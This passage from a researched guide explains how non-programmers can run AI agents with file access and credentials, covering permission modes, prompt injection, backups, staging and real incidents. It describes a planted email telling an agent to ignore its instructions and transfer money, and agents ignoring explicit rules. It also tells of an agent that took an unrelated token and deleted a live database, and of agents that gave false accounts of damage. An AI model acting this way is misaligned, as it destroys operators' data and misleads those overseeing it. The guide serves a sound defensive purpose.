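# Running AI agents with file access and credentials without being a programmer

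## What does running an AI agent involve for someone who does not program?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and using tools in a loop, with little step-by-step direction. A chatbot answers with text that a person can act on or ignore, while an agent opens the files, runs the commands and sends the messages itself. The two overlap in practice because some chatbots also use tools. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, over one week of June 2026. Codex used at least one external tool in 60.3% of exchanges, and ChatGPT did so in 21.9%.

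Companies first sold such agents to programmers, who typed instructions into a terminal, a text-only window for giving a computer commands. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Code for these users in 2025. According to Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), people who had never opened a terminal soon used Claude Code to organise folders and remove duplicate files. In January 2026 the company released Claude Cowork, which uses the same underlying software through a chat window. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that his team wanted to make things "much easier for non-programmers". An agent's operator is whoever sets it up, gives it a task and access, and answers for the result. Many operators are now non-developers, people with no professional software background.

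### One task, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small firm has connected a folder and her email account to an AI agent, and types, "Sort this folder of invoices and email the late payers." A language model can only produce text, so an ordinary program called the harness carries out the actions. The harness sends the model her sentence and a list of tools: list a folder, read a file, move a file, search the mailbox, send an email.

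The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names one tool and its inputs, in this case "list the folder Invoices". The harness checks whether the owner's settings permit the action. If so, it carries out the action and adds the result (eighty file names, say) to the text the model works from. The model then produces the next call, which might open the first invoice. After dozens of calls, it has created folders for paid and overdue invoices, moved the files, looked up six customers' addresses and sent six reminders. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call. That message is also generated text, and it can be wrong about what happened.

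One instruction can therefore lead to many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each instruction set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it), according to a model's reading of the transcripts. In the invoice request, "late" could mean thirty days after the invoice date or one day past the due date, and sorting could mean moving the originals or making copies. If the owner hasn't specified these details, the model will choose for her, probably without telling her.

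An agent can work on a company's servers or directly on the operator's computer. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes a sandbox, an isolated environment on the company's servers where the agent runs code. The agent reaches the operator's computer through a desktop app. The sandbox protects that computer from faulty code, but an agent with access to a mailbox can still send mail from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes computer use, a feature that lets the agent click and type on the operator's screen. No sandbox separates the agent from the computer in this case, and the agent can change files outside the folders the operator connected.

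### Files, credentials and connectors

File access means the harness will open, change or delete files in some location at the model's request. Cowork operators grant it folder by folder. Each grant covers reading, writing and permanent deletion, though Cowork requests confirmation before deleting anything permanently. Anthropic separates read tools, which only fetch content, from write tools, which change something, for example by creating a calendar invite, deleting a file or running a command.

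The agent needs a credential to use anything beyond the computer. A credential is anything that proves the right to use an account or service, such as a password, a login session or an access token. The owner's email provider acts on any request that arrives with a valid credential, whether she or the harness sent it. Each credential has a scope, the set of actions and data it covers. A credential that permits sending mail usually permits sending it to anybody, not just the six late payers.

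Agents get credentials in several ways. Often the operator signs in on the service's own page and the service issues a token to the harness. An agent working in her browser can use the sites where she is already logged in. OpenAI's "dots", which are always-on personal agents, can fill in passwords from a password manager with the user's permission, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). They can also pay for purchases, and the user confirms each payment. An agent with access to a whole laptop may find credentials stored on it. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, pointed out that desktop systems offer no good way to grant access to everything except the password manager, the bank and a few key files, since in practice people do all their work under one user account.

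A connector is a ready-made link between the harness and an outside service such as a mailbox or an accounting package. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for offering tools to agents. Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that the agent's application connects to an MCP server, requests a list of its tools and then calls them by name. Each tool's developer writes its name and description, and no central authority verifies that these fully describe what the tool does. The set of tools can also change during a task. Even a careful operator may learn little about a tool's consequences from reading its name in a permission request.

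### Prompt injection

The model receives the owner's request, the tool descriptions, the invoices and the customers' emails as one body of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from data. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) says that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text in a file, message or web page that the model treats as an instruction. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a summary of her emails, and one of them contains text telling the agent to ignore its instructions and transfer $1,000. In the invoice task, this could happen when the agent searches the mailbox for customers' replies. A stranger might have sent a message telling it to forward the customer list before sending any reminders.

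According to Anthropic, such an attack requires an agent that reads content from outside the sources its user trusts and can take an action that harms her. For data theft, the programmer Simon Willison describes a narrower set of conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta" (Krebs on Security, 2026): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice task as the owner phrased it has all three, in the customer records, the incoming mail and the outgoing reminders. She could remove one by having the agent write drafts through a connection that cannot send, and then sending them herself. Anthropic trains its models to refuse planted instructions and scans incoming content for them, but it still puts the chance of an attack above zero.

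### Three ways to decide what the agent may do

Before a tool call runs, something has to settle whether it may. Current products do this in three ways, often in combination.

Permission prompts let the operator allow or deny each action before the agent takes it. If the agent tries to send an email, for example, the software running it pauses, shows her the action and the recipient's address, and waits for her decision.

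With a standing rule, the user decides in advance whether the harness should allow a whole kind of action, ask her, or never allow it. She might allow the agent to read files in the invoice folder, forbid it to delete anything, and have the harness ask about every email. Under an "ask" rule, she makes each decision at a permission prompt.

In automatic review, a second model does the checking. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier checks each tool call before it runs for actions such as mass deletion of files or the removal of sensitive data. Calls it rates as safe go ahead. The harness blocks those it rates as risky, and the agent tries another approach.

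Cowork combines all three. The operator picks a mode for the session and a setting for each connector tool, and the two together determine what happens, as Anthropic's help page sets out:

| Mode | Tool set to "Always allow" | Tool set to "Needs approval" | Tool set to "Always ask" | Tool set to "Blocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Runs | Asks the operator | Asks the operator | Does not run |
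| Auto | Runs without review, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs unless automatic review flags it | Asks the operator | Does not run |
| Skip | Runs | Runs | Asks the operator | Does not run |

Under "Needs approval", an agent in Manual mode waits for the owner to approve the reminder emails, but in Auto mode it may send them without her approval. Auto is becoming the default on most of Anthropic's paid plans, while Manual remains the default for large organisations in most places where they use Cowork.

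Other vendors handle permissions differently. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Codex had an automatic review setting that was off by default and applied to every tool in the session at once. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted the user for every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. They could not set any permissions in its agent mode, which works in a remote browser.

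The harness, the software that runs the agent, enforces permission rules and approval prompts. It does not enforce instructions written in the request, which the model can fail to follow. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her inbox anyway, Krebs on Security reports.

### Who runs these agents

Non-developers in late 2026 mostly meet three kinds of product. Desktop agents such as Cowork come from the large vendors and need no technical setup. OpenAI's counterpart is ChatGPT Work, whose desktop app uses local files and applications directly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Self-hosted assistants run on the operator's own machine, and the operator has to arrange any isolation. The best known is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program from November 2025 that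 is most useful when it can reach a person's mail, calendar, files and chat apps at once. The third kind is coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which people outside software use for spreadsheets, reports and small tools of their own.

The boundary between agents and ordinary chatbots is also disappearing, so a subscriber may soon be running an agent without having looked for one. Anthropic put chat and Cowork on one screen in September, and Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions* reports that OpenAI plans to do the same with ChatGPT Work. In December, OpenAI added dots to its $20-a-month plan.

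It is hard to say how many of these people are non-developers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had over 5 million weekly users in early June. About 20% of them were "knowledge workers", a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) adds that a little over 5% of users used it for private purposes. After ChatGPT Work appeared in July, the two products together had 10 million users, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut*. By the end of September they had over 35 million weekly users, according to OpenAI figures reported in Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). Neither total separates programmers from other users.

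OpenAI says that non-developer use of Codex rose 137-fold among individual accounts and 189-fold among organisational ones after August 2025. Even after most of that growth, Johnston and colleagues found in June 2026 that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3% of organisational users. They define a non-developer as someone whose recent requests were mostly about things other than software, so the category includes programmers who mostly draft memos and excludes accountants who keep asking for scripts. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every number comes from OpenAI itself.

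Of the 1.2 million Cowork sessions Anthropic sampled in May 2026, 33.4% were for business operations such as reconciling spreadsheets and compiling reports, 16.4% were for writing and slide decks, and 8.7% were for software development. The invoice task is therefore fairly typical of what people do with the product, though the figures don't include users' backgrounds.

### What "safe" means here

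An agent with files and credentials can cause four kinds of loss.

- **Damaged data.** The agent deletes, overwrites or misfiles something. Two invoices share a file name, and one replaces the other during the move.
- **Disclosed data.** The customer list reaches somebody who should not have it.
- **Money spent.** The agent buys or transfers something through an account, or runs up charges for its own use.
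- **Unwanted acts towards other people.** A customer who paid last week receives a stern reminder in the owner's name.

Yan sorts agent actions into four similar categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), but these describe what an agent does, not whether it turns out badly. The owner wants the agent to send emails. The loss comes when it sends the wrong email, or sends the right one to the wrong person, and a rule about "sending" applies equally to good and bad emails.

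A misfiled invoice can be moved back, and a deleted one can be restored if the operator made a backup before the task began. Nobody can unsend a reminder the customer has read, or take back a customer list that a stranger has copied. A shop may refund a purchase, while money sent to a fraudster by bank transfer is often gone. Checking afterwards helps with reversible losses, but the operator has to protect against irreversible ones before the agent acts. According to Anthropic's safety page, users are responsible for messages, purchases and changed data, including those from scheduled tasks that run while they are away.

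A programmer can read a command before approving it and often recognise a dangerous one. She can also isolate the agent from the rest of her computer and network. James Wilson, a technology editor with a background in software and networks, told Krebs on Security that he is not comfortable running these agents without a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), a separate network and strict firewall rules. He suspects that many people just install them on their laptops.

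Getting the task done seems to require less of this. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code, people in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. But that measures whether users got what they set out to get, and a session can count as a success even if the agent damaged a file nobody opened. Anthropic advises Cowork users to watch for unexpected patterns, such as the agent opening files they never mentioned, and does not expect them to validate every command.

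The question is whether an operator can set limits and check results well enough to make up for not knowing how to program. Setting limits means deciding before the task which folders the agent can use, which credentials and scopes it gets, which standing rules it follows, what backups to keep, and how much money it can spend. Checking means comparing what the agent did with what the operator asked for, during the task or after it. Programmers have accidents with agents too, so the operator's record should be compared with a competent programmer's, not with perfect safety. Even by that standard there are reasons for doubt. Agents have destroyed files their operators needed, and people often approve permission prompts without reading them. An operator may also misjudge what a limit covers, or check six reminders, find them well written, and never learn that the agent sent a seventh.

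## What can an agent do to your files, and can it be undone?

In one case below, an agent deleted more than 500 files a second. Whether an operator can recover deleted files depends mostly on which copies existed before the task began and whether the agent could reach them.

### What 290 reports describe

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing file access between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without permission prompts. Of the reports, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report problems with software. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's register of software vulnerabilities (11). They cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers left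 out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destruction.

They sorted the rest into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (demonstrated ways to attack), and 83 weaknesses (flaws not yet shown to cause damage). Their figures on causes cover all 290 reports, while their figures on damage cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, leaving out any where the relevant fact is unknown. They read 100 reports themselves and settled on definitions, then had an AI agent label the full set. They compared its labels with their own on those 100 and reviewed its output, revising the definitions as they went, but they don't report how often the labels matched.

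Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, at 17%. Agents replaced working files with placeholder text, cut files to zero bytes, or put invented data where real data had been. Overwriting can be harder to spot than a wiped disk. The owner sorting her invoices, for example, might still see an invoice in the folder under the right name, but with the wrong contents.

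In 42% of the reports, the harm went beyond the project, the folder where the user had started the agent. It reached system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets (13%). One agent installing a connector corrupted a settings file, then deleted it along with every access token stored there.

Zhong and colleagues class 40% of the cases as unrecoverable (23% total losses and 17% partial ones). Another 31% were easy to reverse, and 29% took substantial effort, such as rebuilding from backups. The 40% figure also depends on what copies users kept. Their example of a total loss is personal data that had no backup, and their example of a partial loss is work that a programmer had not yet saved to a version history. The same deletion would have counted as easy to reverse for a user with better copies, but no backup can reverse a leak.

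In these reports, users noticed the harm much more often than agents acknowledged it. In the reports that record the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, such as made-up recovery steps or test results. These false accounts are one reason to keep a log that the agent does not write. Among users whose awareness is known, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never noticed. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which were typically silent thefts of credentials. The 83% figure is almost certainly too high for ordinary use, because people don't report a changed file they haven't noticed.

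### Why it happened

Zhong and colleagues trace each report to the model, the harness, the user, or more than one of these, so the counts overlap. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105.

Most of the model's failures were plain mistakes. In 76 reports it pursued the wrong goal, for instance deleting files that the user had asked it to archive or rename. In 50 it pursued the right goal but went too far. One user asked the agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In 27 it used a tool wrongly, and a single wrong character can make such an error destructive. On many systems "~" stands for the user's home folder, which contains nearly all their files. Willison (2025) quoted a case in which Claude Code erased most of a user's Mac because a delete command accidentally included "~/" after three small folders.

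Telling the agent what to avoid did not reliably help. In 38 of the 290 reports, the model ignored an explicit instruction. In 28, the instruction was missing from the text the model works from, because the harness shortens that text during long sessions. A better model would not fix the second problem, because it would not receive the instruction either. Prompt injection was involved in only 21 reports.

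The harness had the highest count because it is supposed to catch such mistakes. Its command filters missed dangerous commands, and its sandboxes didn't protect the files inside them. In 130 reports, a fixed policy didn't suit the task. Some policies were too loose to prevent damage, while others were so strict that people got annoyed and turned them off. One user of Cursor, a coding program, turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

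Users contributed mostly through how they handled approvals. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command whose effect on the files was hard to tell. Programming skill would help somewhat with those 31, but it would do little about a model that stops following an instruction halfway through a session.

These numbers don't measure how often a session ends in damage, because an agent that tidies a folder without trouble produces no complaint on GitHub. The count for each harness also depends on how many people use it and whether its maker runs a public page for complaints. The named products are coding agents, whose users often keep a version history. People who hand over a folder of invoices probably have fewer old versions to go back to and take longer to notice a changed file, so their chances of recovery may be worse than the study's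 figures suggest. But they also run fewer of the scripts and build commands that were involved in many of the accidents.

### The family photos

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in San Francisco, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to his post, quoted in The Indian Express' *I nearly had a heart attack*, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he granted it. The agent also began rearranging her photos. It later explained that its script had run a delete command on what it took for a separate, empty folder, according to Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*. That folder held fifteen years of photos from her camera, more than 15,000 of them according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*.

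Davidov could not find the photos in the Trash, because the agent had deleted them with a terminal command. They were also missing from iCloud, Apple's online storage, which had already copied the new folder arrangement without them. His wife did not use Time Machine, Apple's backup program, and recovery tools that search a disk for remnants found nothing. He then called Apple, whose staff pointed him to a feature that keeps files for 30 days after they disappear from iCloud Drive. When he used it, tens of thousands of files loaded.

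The account is Davidov's own. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* presents it as an allegation and lists a single press report. Davidov had approved the removal of temporary files, but he does not say in his post whether that approval also let the agent delete the photo folder or whether the script ran without any prompt.

### The 48,218 files

The next case is less well documented. A developer described it on Reddit in September 2026 and later deleted the post, and the press accounts are all based on that post or an archived copy. They agree on the main events and the numbers but differ on some details.

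The developer asked Claude Code to make eleven repairs to his software for analysing old stock-options data. TechRadar's *I broke something* reports that he told it to copy the relevant files, work on the copies, test them and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well, but the eleventh required a fresh "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that the existing program for building the mirror could not refresh it in place, so the agent wrote its own script to clear out the old mirror.

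The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but open folders elsewhere on the computer. These junctions led to the developer's live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script had a safeguard against symbolic links, a different kind of folder link, but that the safeguard did not cover junctions. In TechRadar's version, the script protected the junctions themselves but not the folders beneath them. Either way, the script followed the links and deleted the files they led to. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Subtracting the 7,332 that were meant to be deleted leaves 48,218 from the live project.

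The agent then stopped and wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

Craig had a version history, but the script deleted that too. Programmers commonly use Git, a program that stores every saved version of a project in a hidden folder inside the project. The script deleted the parts of that folder that held the contents and the history, leaving only an index of 7,221 file names. In the archived copy of his post, Craig admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly. Doing so would have given him a copy on another company's servers. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* notes that there is no firm information on how much he recovered.

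Many of the roughly 1,400 replies blamed him for neglecting basic practice, and they were right about backups. But he had taken some of the precautions expected of a careful operator, telling the agent to leave the originals alone and having it work in a test copy. The copy wasn't separate from the originals, and a person could open every folder in it without seeing the difference. If the story is accurate, skill had little to do with why this programmer lost his files and Davidov's wife got hers back. Apple had kept a copy of her files that the agent's command did not reach.

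### Which copies survive

The recycle bin, cloud sync, version history and a separate backup protect against different kinds of damage. The table shows how each handles the two most common kinds and damage that the operator discovers late.

| Protection | A command deletes the file | The agent overwrites the file | The operator notices after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle bin or Trash | No help | No help | No help |
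| Cloud sync | Helps only if the service retains deleted files | Helps only if the service keeps earlier versions | Often too late |
| Version history on the same computer | Helps, unless the agent deletes the history too | Helps, for saved versions of the files it tracks | Helps, if the history survives |
| Backup on an unplugged drive or in a separate account | Restores the file as it was at the last backup | Restores the file as it was at the last backup | Helps only if the operator keeps older backups |

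The bin is the protection most people know best, but it is no use against the ways agents most often do damage. When you drag a file to the bin or press the delete key in a file window, the computer moves the file to a holding folder. A delete command in a terminal or script usually removes the file directly. Overwriting a file doesn't put the old version in the bin either, because the file still exists.

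A sync service keeps the same files on several devices, so deleting a file on one device also deletes it on the others. The Eclectic Light Company, a site about Macs, calls cloud storage "a valuable adjunct, not a substitute for local backups". A separate feature of the same service, which keeps removed files for 30 days, saved the photos. If Davidov's wife had first opened the folder in April, those files would already have been gone.

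Some services also keep earlier versions of each file. In the autumn of 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that the agent had deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023 and had not restored them. It had not yet edited the lecture notes. The message said he might be able to restore the files from Dropbox, a sync service, and Baude recovered everything from Dropbox's version history, according to NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he told the story as a public warning.

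Baude's experience is perhaps the most useful of these cases for someone who does not program. Renumbering pages doesn't sound like a task that could endanger a syllabus, so he had no particular reason to take precautions. He got his files back because the service he stored them in had already been keeping old versions.

A local history such as Git is more precise, since it can show what changed between two saved versions. But Zhong and colleagues point out that it covers only the files the user has told it to track, which often leaves out large and sensitive ones, and that it misses everything outside the project. It is also stored in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, as Craig found.

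Backups have the same weakness when the agent can reach them. Grigorev, a developer whose sites included DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that sets up and removes rented servers according to a written description. The agent ran Terraform's "destroy" operation on a description that covered the live website. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that this wiped a database with two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots, or stored copies, that Grigorev had counted on as backups. The agent could delete the snapshots with the same access it used to delete the database. Amazon, which rented him the servers, helped restore the data within about a day.

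A backup is safe from an agent only if the agent can't delete it with the access it has during the task. A second folder on the same laptop isn't safe if the agent can write to it, and neither is an external drive that stays plugged in if the agent can use the whole computer. An agent that can only change the local Dropbox folder can't delete the old versions on Dropbox's servers, but one working in a browser where the operator is signed in to Dropbox might be able to. An unplugged drive is safe as long as the operator leaves it unplugged until she has checked the agent's work. If she connects it too early, the backup program may copy the damage onto it, and if the drive holds only one backup, the good version is lost.

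### Holding changes back

These protections deal with damage after it has reached the real files. Staging instead keeps an agent's file changes separate from the real files until the operator accepts them. To test the idea, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a prototype that sits between the agent and the disk, in the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files.

In the invoice task, YoloFS would work roughly like this. When the agent moves an invoice to the "Overdue" folder, YoloFS records the move in a journal and leaves the real file where it was. When the agent opens a spreadsheet to edit it, YoloFS makes a copy for the edits. The agent sees the folder as if its changes had taken effect, so it can carry on working. When it finishes, the owner gets a list of the files it has added, modified, deleted and renamed. If one invoice had replaced another with the same name, the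 list would show a deletion she hadn't asked for. She can accept the changes, discard them all, or leave them for later. The agent cannot accept or discard them for her.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a summary of what the command did to the files. If the summary looks wrong, the agent can return to the snapshot from before the command and try something else. A snapshot can't undo the reading of a file, so for reading, YoloFS sends the operator a prompt that names the file a command is trying to open, whatever the command looks like. If the operator doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

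To test this, the researchers wrote eleven tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a command for formatting code also deleted documents, and a packaging command deleted the material it had just packaged. Some of the commands were readable scripts, while others hid the damage behind several layers of files or inside a finished program that nobody could read. Claude Code on its own failed ten tasks and asked the user before going ahead with the other. GitHub's Copilot also failed ten and asked about one, though a different one. Google's Gemini failed nine and could not run the command in the other two. Codex asked to run the commands outside its sandbox, but its prompt showed only the command, not its effects.

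With YoloFS, Claude Code did no damage to the real files in any of the eleven tasks. In eight of them, it read the summary, judged that the changes did not fit the task, and went back to the snapshot without help. In one of these eight, a code-checking program had deleted two files, which Claude Code called unusual for such a tool.

In the remaining three tasks the agent accepted the damage. One script copied the source files to a new place and then deleted the originals, which the agent took for a normal part of the job. The other two replaced settings files with new contents that the agent judged to be expected. Zhong and colleagues call these cases "user-correctable", since the changes were still waiting for a decision. But no people took part in the experiment, so it did not measure whether a user would have looked at a changed settings file and rejected it. The agent knew what the task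 was and still saw nothing wrong in these cases. An operator who doesn't know what the file is for would have little basis for judging the change. She could check her own invoices more easily, because she knows how many there are and roughly what each should contain.

A second experiment tested whether staging gets in the way of ordinary work. It used 112 small tasks, each a single operation such as copying, moving or deleting a file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so a low number of prompts is not unique to YoloFS, but its prompts show different information. Here too a program answered the prompts, always choosing to allow, so the experiment measured how often the software interrupts, not how well people respond.

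Most non-developers could not use YoloFS today, because it runs only on Linux and its users review and accept changes by typing commands. It also covers only files, so it could hold back the renaming of an invoice but not the sending of a reminder email.

### What ordinary products offer

The undo features that non-developers can use come mostly from storage and backup products. Dropbox keeps earlier versions of files, and iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for 30 days. Macs have Time Machine, and Windows has Shadow Copy, which keeps earlier versions of files on the same computer.

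These are worth switching on, but unlike with YoloFS, the agent's changes reach the real files first, and the operator then has to find out which ones went wrong. Zhong and colleagues point out that per-file versions do not show which changes came from the same session, and that restoring a whole disk to an earlier state can discard the user's unrelated work. Baude knew where to begin because the agent's message listed what it had deleted. An operator whose agent carries on regardless, as 68% did in the study, gets no such list.

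She can imitate staging manually by giving the agent a copy of the folder, checking the result, and replacing the original only when she is satisfied. This takes disk space and a few minutes, and it works better for a folder of documents than for files other people are editing at the same time.

### A restore test

The following test checks both the agent and the backup without any commands. It is best done with a folder of ordinary documents before the first real task.

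1. Copy the folder to a new place outside the original. Look for links to other folders, which Windows and macOS usually mark with a small arrow on the icon. If there are any, choose a different folder, since a link can lead the agent from the copy back to the originals.
2. Write down the number of files in the copy and their total size. On Windows both are under "Properties", and on a Mac under "Get Info", which counts folders as well as files.
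3. Give the agent access to the copy and to nothing else, and let it do the task.
4. Count again. Sorting eighty invoices should leave eighty files. If there are seventy-nine, one has probably overwritten another with the same name. A correct count can still hide damaged contents, so sort the files by size, look for any of zero bytes, and open a handful next to the originals.
5. Now test the backup. Pick an unimportant file that the backup already includes and put a spare copy of it on a memory stick. Delete the file, then delete it from the recycle bin too, so that the bin cannot help. Restore it from the backup and open it.

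People are most likely to skip the fifth step, which often reveals a mundane problem, such as a backup that stopped running in March or never included the desktop. If the restored file opens and matches the spare copy, the operator also knows how long it takes to restore one file and can estimate the time for eighty. Anyone who relies on a sync service should check how many days it keeps deleted files, and count the files in the real folder again before that period ends.

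## What changes when the agent holds credentials?

The owner of the small firm can restore a deleted invoice from a backup, but a backup won't help if a stranger gets her mailbox password. To damage a file, someone has to reach the computer or account that holds it, whereas a password works from any computer that can connect to the service. It gives access to everything she can open there, including parts she wasn't thinking of when she handed it over. If she kept the password in a text file, deleting the file won't stop anyone who has already read or copied it from using the password. She has to make the service stop accepting it, which is called revocation.

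### Four kinds of credential

Operators commonly give agents other credentials besides passwords. An access token is a long string of characters that a program sends instead of a password. A browser session begins when the owner signs in to a site. The site gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. OAuth is a standard for delegated login. The owner approves a list of permissions on the service's own page, and the harness gets a token instead of her password.

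Services differ in the details, but this is the usual pattern:

| Credential | What it opens | When it stops working | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved password | The whole account, often including its security settings | When someone changes it | Change the password, then sign out all devices |
| Logged-in browser session | Nearly everything the owner can do on that site | After hours, weeks or months | Sign out all devices on the service's security page |
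| Access token | Whatever its creator chose, sometimes the whole account | On a set date, or never | Delete it on the page where the owner created it |
| Delegated login (OAuth) | The permissions on the approval page | Often only when the owner withdraws approval, because the harness can renew its token | Remove the agent from the account's list of connected apps |

Changing a password doesn't necessarily cancel the tokens and connected apps on the same account, so a thief may still have access if the owner does nothing else.

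OAuth is usually the best choice for a non-developer because she can revoke one agent's access without affecting anything else. But the agent's access is still as broad as the permissions she approves. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) warns that connectors inherit the user's full permissions. Borah works for a company that sells security software for agents, but the point holds for anyone whose work account has access to every client's folder.

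Browser sessions are the easiest credential to hand over without noticing, because nobody types a password or reads a list of permissions. According to Borah, Anthropic blocks banking sites by default but leaves users to block healthcare portals and password managers themselves. Alpert sees the browser as a promising place to set limits, since it already keeps each site's cookies away from other sites. She hoped for a browser that lets people choose which sites an agent may use. A second browser profile partly does this. It starts without cookies, so an agent working in it can use only the accounts the owner signs in to there, provided the owner doesn't let the browser copy saved passwords across.

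### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells booking and payment software to car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its founder had a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, doing routine work in a test environment, which is meant to be separate from the live system. The agent deleted the live database in nine seconds. As Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, tells the story, it took four conditions together:

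1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in the test environment. It did not stop to ask. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a rented disk, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
2. It went looking for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could do anything in his Railway account.
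3. Railway's API, the channel through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume at once without asking for confirmation.
4. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

The agent's written instructions also prohibited destructive commands that nobody had requested. When asked why it had deleted the data, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It generated this explanation afterward, so the explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. It is better evidence that the agent had been given the rules and broke them anyway.

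The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Earlier press reports that describe months of data as not fully recoverable, such as Techzine's, are out of date.

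Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the recovery. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups themselves. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Abdelwahab doesn't say outright that the restored data came from the disaster backups, but that is the natural reading.

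He also explains that someone who deleted a volume in Railway's control panel already had 48 hours to undo it, while a program, such as an agent, that sent the same command through the API had no such period. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours and also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane had asked for something stricter, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. As with iCloud's 30 days, an undo period helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed quickly and was writing to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

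The two accounts disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had power over everything, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but that its page didn't make the choice obvious. Each seems to be right about a different kind of limit. Abdelwahab describes limits on where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. Even a token limited to the live environment, where a company would manage its web addresses, might have been able to delete the live volume.

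Few non-developers rent storage volumes, but many have an old token or password in a forgotten text file. It may give access to more than the owner originally needed it for. She can check a token's permissions on the page where she created it, and delete the token if she no longer remembers why it exists.

### Leaks through prompt injection

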